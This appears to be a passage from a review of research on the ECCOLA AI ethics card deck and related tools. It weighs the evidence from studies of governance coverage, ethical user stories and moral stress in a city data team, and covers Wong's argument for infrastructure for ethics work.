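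The same ten Jyväskylä researchers, Vakkuri among them, wrote the governance paper. They checked the text of each card for practices that help an organisation govern AI, in three categories: corporate governance (oversight and accountability), data governance (including maintaining data quality) and information governance (including good record-keeping). They found corporate governance practices in all 21 cards, but data governance in only 12 and information governance in 11.

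Agbese and colleagues conclude that information governance is the main gap. The difference is only one card, so it would be fairer to call both patchy. They recorded only whether a card included a practice, not how well the card covered it, and a card on human agency may not need advice on record-keeping. Their analysis can help revise the deck, but it provides no evidence about how teams use the deck.

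### Later tools

Researchers elsewhere have since compared other approaches with ECCOLA. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) describes it as validated through case studies, which is generous given the evidence from companies as of 2021. The paper's main criticism is that ECCOLA and similar frameworks depend heavily on the continuing involvement of diverse stakeholders. It explores using large language models (LLMs) to help produce ethical requirements instead. That might save time, but ECCOLA is partly meant to make developers discuss the issues themselves.

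Two recent studies collected feedback on other AI ethics tools. Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025), in *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, present an open-source online guide organised by stages of development. They sent a survey to 40 autonomous driving companies and received nine responses. Participants found the guide relatable but wanted more detail, precise instructions and examples, much as the Jyväskylä students had in 2019. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) reports more positive feedback on a separate set of cards about values and harms. Participants rated the cards' clarity 6.57 out of 7 on average, and some said the cards made them slow down. These results support the general idea of using cards to start a discussion. Neither tool is a successor to ECCOLA, and neither study tests whether ECCOLA works.

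### Who should do the work

Vakkuri and colleagues intend ECCOLA for developers and product owners, who decide what a team builds next. They write that "ethics cannot be outsourced" and that a company can't implement it by hiring an ethics expert. As in their survey article, they want ethics included in a system's requirements, in terms that its developers understand. They reason that developers build their own values into a system through everyday decisions, many of which an outside expert would never see.

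This is a good argument against leaving ethics entirely to a specialist, but a weak argument against employing one. A team using the cards can discover a problem it doesn't know how to solve. Antikainen and colleagues accept that developers and product owners lack some of the necessary expertise, so their model brings in other people. An expert could advise on a difficult trade-off while the team remained responsible for the decision and for building it into the product.

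*Implementing AI ethics in practice and the question of ’who?’*, published online in the journal *AI and Ethics* in December 2025, examines roles in AI ethics rather than ECCOLA. It reports interviews with managers and developers at three companies, each of which approached AI ethics differently, and sets out four general ways of dividing the responsibility.

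## Ethical requirements and the strain on developers

A team can fill in an ECCOLA card with good intentions and still build the product it had already planned. Developers work from the backlog, so Vakkuri and his colleagues looked for a way to write ethical decisions in the form developers already use for their other work. They call the result an ethical user story, which states an ethical requirement such as a limit on data collection.

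### Writing an ethical user story

Halme, Jantunen and colleagues (2024), in *Making ethics practical*, give an example from a project to develop an AI system for harbour terminals. The customer wanted the system to be ethical, and the project used ECCOLA to decide what that meant. The story took shape in four steps:

1. **Raise a question.** Card 7 asks what personal data the system collects, and why.
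2. **Write a requirement.** A passenger wants the system not to store their data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal it.
3. **Put it on the backlog.** The story gets a priority and a time estimate, like any other. It also gets an "ethical reference", here "ECCOLA #7", so that people can trace it back to the card.
4. **Set a test of completion.** Data storage must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. The privacy policy must be communicated and in force, and the system must anonymise or destroy identifying data within the legal time limit.

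The time limit is the easiest of these to test, because a tester can search for records older than the limit. Whether storage follows the GDPR is partly a legal question, and developers would probably have to break it down further before they could mark it as done.

Ethical requirements can be functional or non-functional. A functional requirement describes something the system does, such as deleting a passenger's record on request. A non-functional requirement describes a quality the whole system must have, such as security. The harbour story is mostly non-functional, since it applies to every part of the system that handles passenger data. It is therefore hard to finish for good, because a feature added later could start storing data again.

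In their 2022 proposal, a short paper for a conference tutorial, Kemell and colleagues said that ethical user stories could express both kinds of requirement. They reported no new experiment. They mainly argued that existing technical tools, such as those for detecting bias, help only people who already know which ethical problem they have. Writing requirements, they said, would make a team look for the problem first.

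### Trials with students and a port project

The group had first tried the idea in 2021, with 15 teams of master's students at Jyväskylä who spent six weeks on a project for a real company. Nine teams wrote their user stories using four ECCOLA cards, on stakeholders, privacy, security and reliability. The other six used a deck that explained how to write user stories but didn't cover ethics. These six teams served as a control group, which the trials of ECCOLA itself had lacked. The researchers scored the stories with INVEST, a checklist for whether a story is independent, negotiable, valuable, estimable, small and testable.

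| | Teams with ECCOLA | Control teams |
|---|---|---|
| Stories written | 179 | 119 |
| Stories mainly about people rather than technology | 61% | 31% |
| Stories about usability | 29% | 9% |
| Stories about security | 15% | 15% |
| Average INVEST score | 61% | 53% |
| Score for independence from other stories | 70% | 47% |

The ECCOLA teams wrote better stories by this measure, and about as many per team. They also had more experience with agile development, which could explain some of the difference in quality.

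It is less clear that the ECCOLA teams' stories were more ethical. The cards on privacy, security and reliability did not make those subjects more common in the stories. The researchers inferred that the teams had considered ethics more, largely because their stories were more often about people. But a story can be about people without addressing an ethical issue, such as one about making a menu clearer.

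Next, 27 of the same students each wrote stories for an imaginary system, some with ECCOLA and some without. Five evaluators decided that 54 of the 137 stories dealt with an ethical issue covered by the cards. Halme and colleagues don't report how many of the 54 came from students who had the cards, so readers can't tell whether the cards helped. They found that ethical stories seemed to take no longer to write than others, based on the students' own reported times, which averaged 18 minutes a story.

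The group then moved to a project in which ten industrial partners and five research institutes were working on AI for ports. At three online workshops, 51 people from industry and universities discussed the ECCOLA cards and produced 367 notes. Eight Jyväskylä researchers working as developers on the project turned the notes into 254 user stories. A few discussions had produced many requirements, but the people who wrote them came from the university that had created ECCOLA. Developers new to the cards might have found writing them harder.

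Some of the port stories were purely technical, covering backups and testing for example, but had an ethical purpose. The researchers therefore dropped their assumption that an ethical user story must be about people, which further weakens the comparison they had made in 2021. They now require a story to have an ethical motive and to cite an ethical framework, such as ECCOLA or a set of guidelines. The citation explains why a task exists, but a team could cite the privacy card on a story that hardly protects privacy.

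None of these studies showed that better-written requirements changed a finished system. Teachers on the 2021 course checked whether the teams had implemented their stories, and the teams had built some that the researchers considered ethical. But the researchers did not compare the products, and they had no data on implementation from the two later exercises. They relied on the common assumption that developers are more likely to build well-written stories. All three trials used ECCOLA, so they can't show how well the method works with other frameworks.

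### A city team and its ethics owner

In the autumn of 2023, Sonja Rattay, the doctoral researcher from Copenhagen, observed a team that was already putting ethical tasks on its backlog. *Moral Stress in Technical Practice* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2024) gave a short first account of the research, and *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) gave a full one. Rattay did the fieldwork. In the acknowledgements of the thesis *You are doing it wrong* (2024), Rattay thanks Vakkuri for the study's central concept, moral stress, which put a name to something Rattay had been talking about for two years.

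The team worked for an unnamed major European city. The city had published a manifesto on the responsible use of data about five years earlier, and its ethics experts and designers had developed a toolkit (not ECCOLA) to go with it. In a workshop, a team defines what its project is for and whom it serves, connects the manifesto's values to the project, rates itself on each value, and decides what to do about the risks. An expert leads the first workshop, and the team runs later ones itself.

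Rattay spent five weeks with two teams in person and attended meetings online for a total of three months before and after. The fieldwork included 13 formal interviews, 30 team meetings and 15 other sessions. Rattay also helped with one of the projects, a route planner for people with impaired mobility. The published papers focus on the team that kept using the toolkit. That team had five core members, who appear under pseudonyms in the 2025 paper.

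Moral stress is anxiety about whether one can meet one's moral obligations. Nurses have long been familiar with it, for example when they know what a patient needs but lack the time or authority to provide it. It can also arise when someone must choose between two options that both seem right or both seem wrong.

Within the team, the strain fell most heavily on Nadine, a data scientist who had become its "ethics owner", a term the researchers substituted for the city's own, which they withheld. She organised the workshops and turned the ideas from them into backlog tasks. The team planned its work in three-week sprints and would not consider anything sizeable that wasn't on the backlog, so an idea that Nadine left out was unlikely to go further.

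Turning an idea into a task required decisions. One workshop produced the idea of planning for a second type of user, with more complicated accessibility needs. Nadine added an instruction to work with a designer because she worried that somebody would forget. She also combined defining this user and finding out what the user needed into one task, since separate tasks would slow everything down. These decisions affected whom the route planner would serve, and she made them largely on her own.

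Nadine wanted ethics to become normal, shared work. Her colleagues valued what she did, reviewed one another's work and could talk openly about doubts. Even so, she disliked the title. "It feels heavy," she told Rattay, explaining that she takes responsibility very seriously. In their survey article, Vakkuri and colleagues had warned companies against leaving ethics to one person. Ethics fell to Nadine even in a supportive team, because somebody had to decide what each ethical concern meant in practice.

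### Responsibility without authority

People elsewhere in the organisation wanted AI quickly. After ChatGPT was released, other departments took a keen interest in the team's work, and senior managers asked for an internal version of the chatbot. The team kept asking who it was for and why they were building it. Paul, an AI specialist, wondered whether people saw language models as the answer to every problem just because they were convenient.

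The city had lawyers to check whether projects were legal. The workshops had taught the team to notice problems even in projects that met every regulation, but the team had no authority to stop those projects. Its members became unofficial gatekeepers, deciding which doubts to raise with the managers who would make the final choice. Civil servants could not make some decisions, which were reserved for politicians.

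Other worries concerned people outside the organisation. The team had built a computer vision model to measure how much of each pavement was free for wheelchair users. They realised that the same model could detect badly parked bicycles and misplaced flowerpots, and that officials could use it to issue fines without making the streets easier to use. "We were so well-meaning," Paul said, before wondering whether they should have done the project at all.

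The route planner raised a different problem, because helping people avoid inaccessible streets might reduce the pressure on other departments to repair them. The team couldn't rebuild the streets, but it added a task to share data on obstacles with officials. It also decided to tell the public that the pilot would not work for everybody. The toolkit affected the team's plans, but the researchers didn't measure whether residents got a better service.

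In the thesis, Rattay adds that ethical questions fitted badly into agile planning. Other departments usually brought the team projects that were already partly designed, so there was no clear point at which to start discussing ethics. There was no obvious end either, because a team can pass a user story's completion test and still doubt that it has done enough. Members of the city team settled for "good enough" and felt guilty about it.

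### How far one team's experience goes

Rattay and colleagues' detailed observations of one team show that moral stress can occur even when people have a tailored toolkit, expert help and kind colleagues, and they make it fairly clear how. But one team isn't enough to establish how common the stress is, or that it is an unavoidable consequence of ethics tools, as the researchers claim.

It is also hard to separate the toolkit's effects from other influences on the team. The team was under pressure from the excitement about AI, and an outside researcher was watching it work. Its members repeatedly asked what they were doing wrong, perhaps partly because someone they took for an expert was present. Rattay arrived after the team had started using the toolkit, so there was no earlier period for comparison. The researchers identified moral stress from interviews and notes rather than with a questionnaire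 such as the moral distress scale that nursing researchers published in 2001.

The researchers suggest that moral stress can explain why so many ethics tools fail to catch on. But the team they studied kept using its toolkit despite the stress. The evidence that moral stress makes people withdraw comes mainly from other professions, where it has led some to avoid difficult situations or change jobs.

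The other team that Rattay visited comes closest to a counterexample. Only a few of its members cared about the ethics work. Some argued, "we are always working human-centred, so we are already ethical", and said they had no sensitive data. The team was full of conflict, and Rattay thinks its members avoided ethical questions to protect themselves. That is possible, but they may simply have thought the questions irrelevant, and the two teams differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which explanation is right.

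### Awareness and the power to act

Vakkuri's earlier research treated developers' lack of awareness as a problem to solve, and he and his colleagues count greater awareness among ECCOLA's main effects. In the city study, however, the team became more aware of possible harms than of ways to address them, and its members took their discomfort as a sign of failure. Rattay and colleagues think it was closer to a sign that the team was taking the work seriously. Feeling comfortable about the pavement model would have reduced the team's stress without making cyclists any safer from unfair fines.

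The study isn't a test of ECCOLA. The city had an ambitious manifesto and a designated ethics owner, and ECCOLA requires neither. However, ECCOLA also includes questions that have no ready answers, so its users could experience similar stress, but researchers would have to study those users to find out.

Rattay and colleagues recommend debriefing sessions where developers can talk about how the work feels and admit to feeling inadequate. They say organisations should tell developers that discomfort does not necessarily mean they have done something wrong. Managers should accept that ethical work will complicate projects, and should make wider changes instead of expecting a technical team to manage alone. The researchers didn't test these remedies.

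Richmond Wong, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, puts more weight on power. In *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, Wong (2025) describes a designer, Francine, whose employer sold software to an organisation involved in harming migrant families. When the client asked for help, Francine and a colleague drafted a letter of objection. Francine had recognised the problem and spoken up, as ethics tools encourage people to do, but a senior executive's reply amounted to "do your job", and the company hired a contractor to help the client instead.

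Wong argues that researchers should therefore work on infrastructure, by which he means the routines, relationships, standards and laws that determine what a developer can do. For example, companies could count ethics work in performance reviews, developers could build networks of allies, and researchers could help write standards that make ethical concerns part of existing procedures. Some employees already use compulsory privacy assessments to raise questions about fairness.

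The two sets of remedies overlap, since Rattay and colleagues also want organisations to change, and Wong cites their study as evidence of the emotional work involved. But a debriefing session mainly helps people cope with having little power, while a formal right to challenge a project would give them more. The city team probably needed both, because Nadine's colleagues could comfort her but had no authority to decide whether the city should build its own chatbot.

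Wong acknowledges that making ethics work more visible can also expose employees to retaliation. Most of the examples come from American companies. Wong still sees a use for tools, provided their designers consider whether the intended users have the power to act on them and can do so safely. Like the debriefing sessions, the proposal is supported by argument but still needs testing.

### Privacy and teaching

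The BUGGED project and the Nokia Foundation grant for Vakkuri's year in Copenhagen both supported the 2025 paper. Vakkuri's other work for BUGGED is about technology in people's private lives. University of Vaasa's *Publications* (2024) lists a paper he co-wrote on privacy and GDPR compliance at Replika, an AI companion app, and others on the ethics of household robots that use generative AI. The programme in University of Vaasa's *Beyond BUGGED* includes a short talk by him and Emmanuel Anti on "playing with privacy" at the project's final seminar on 26 August 2026.

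Vakkuri co-edited the proceedings of the Conference on Technology Ethics 2025, which include *Teaching in the Age of AI* (Kaila, Lempinen and Nevaranta, 2026), a survey of 302 higher education teachers about their experiences of AI and their ethical views on its use in education.
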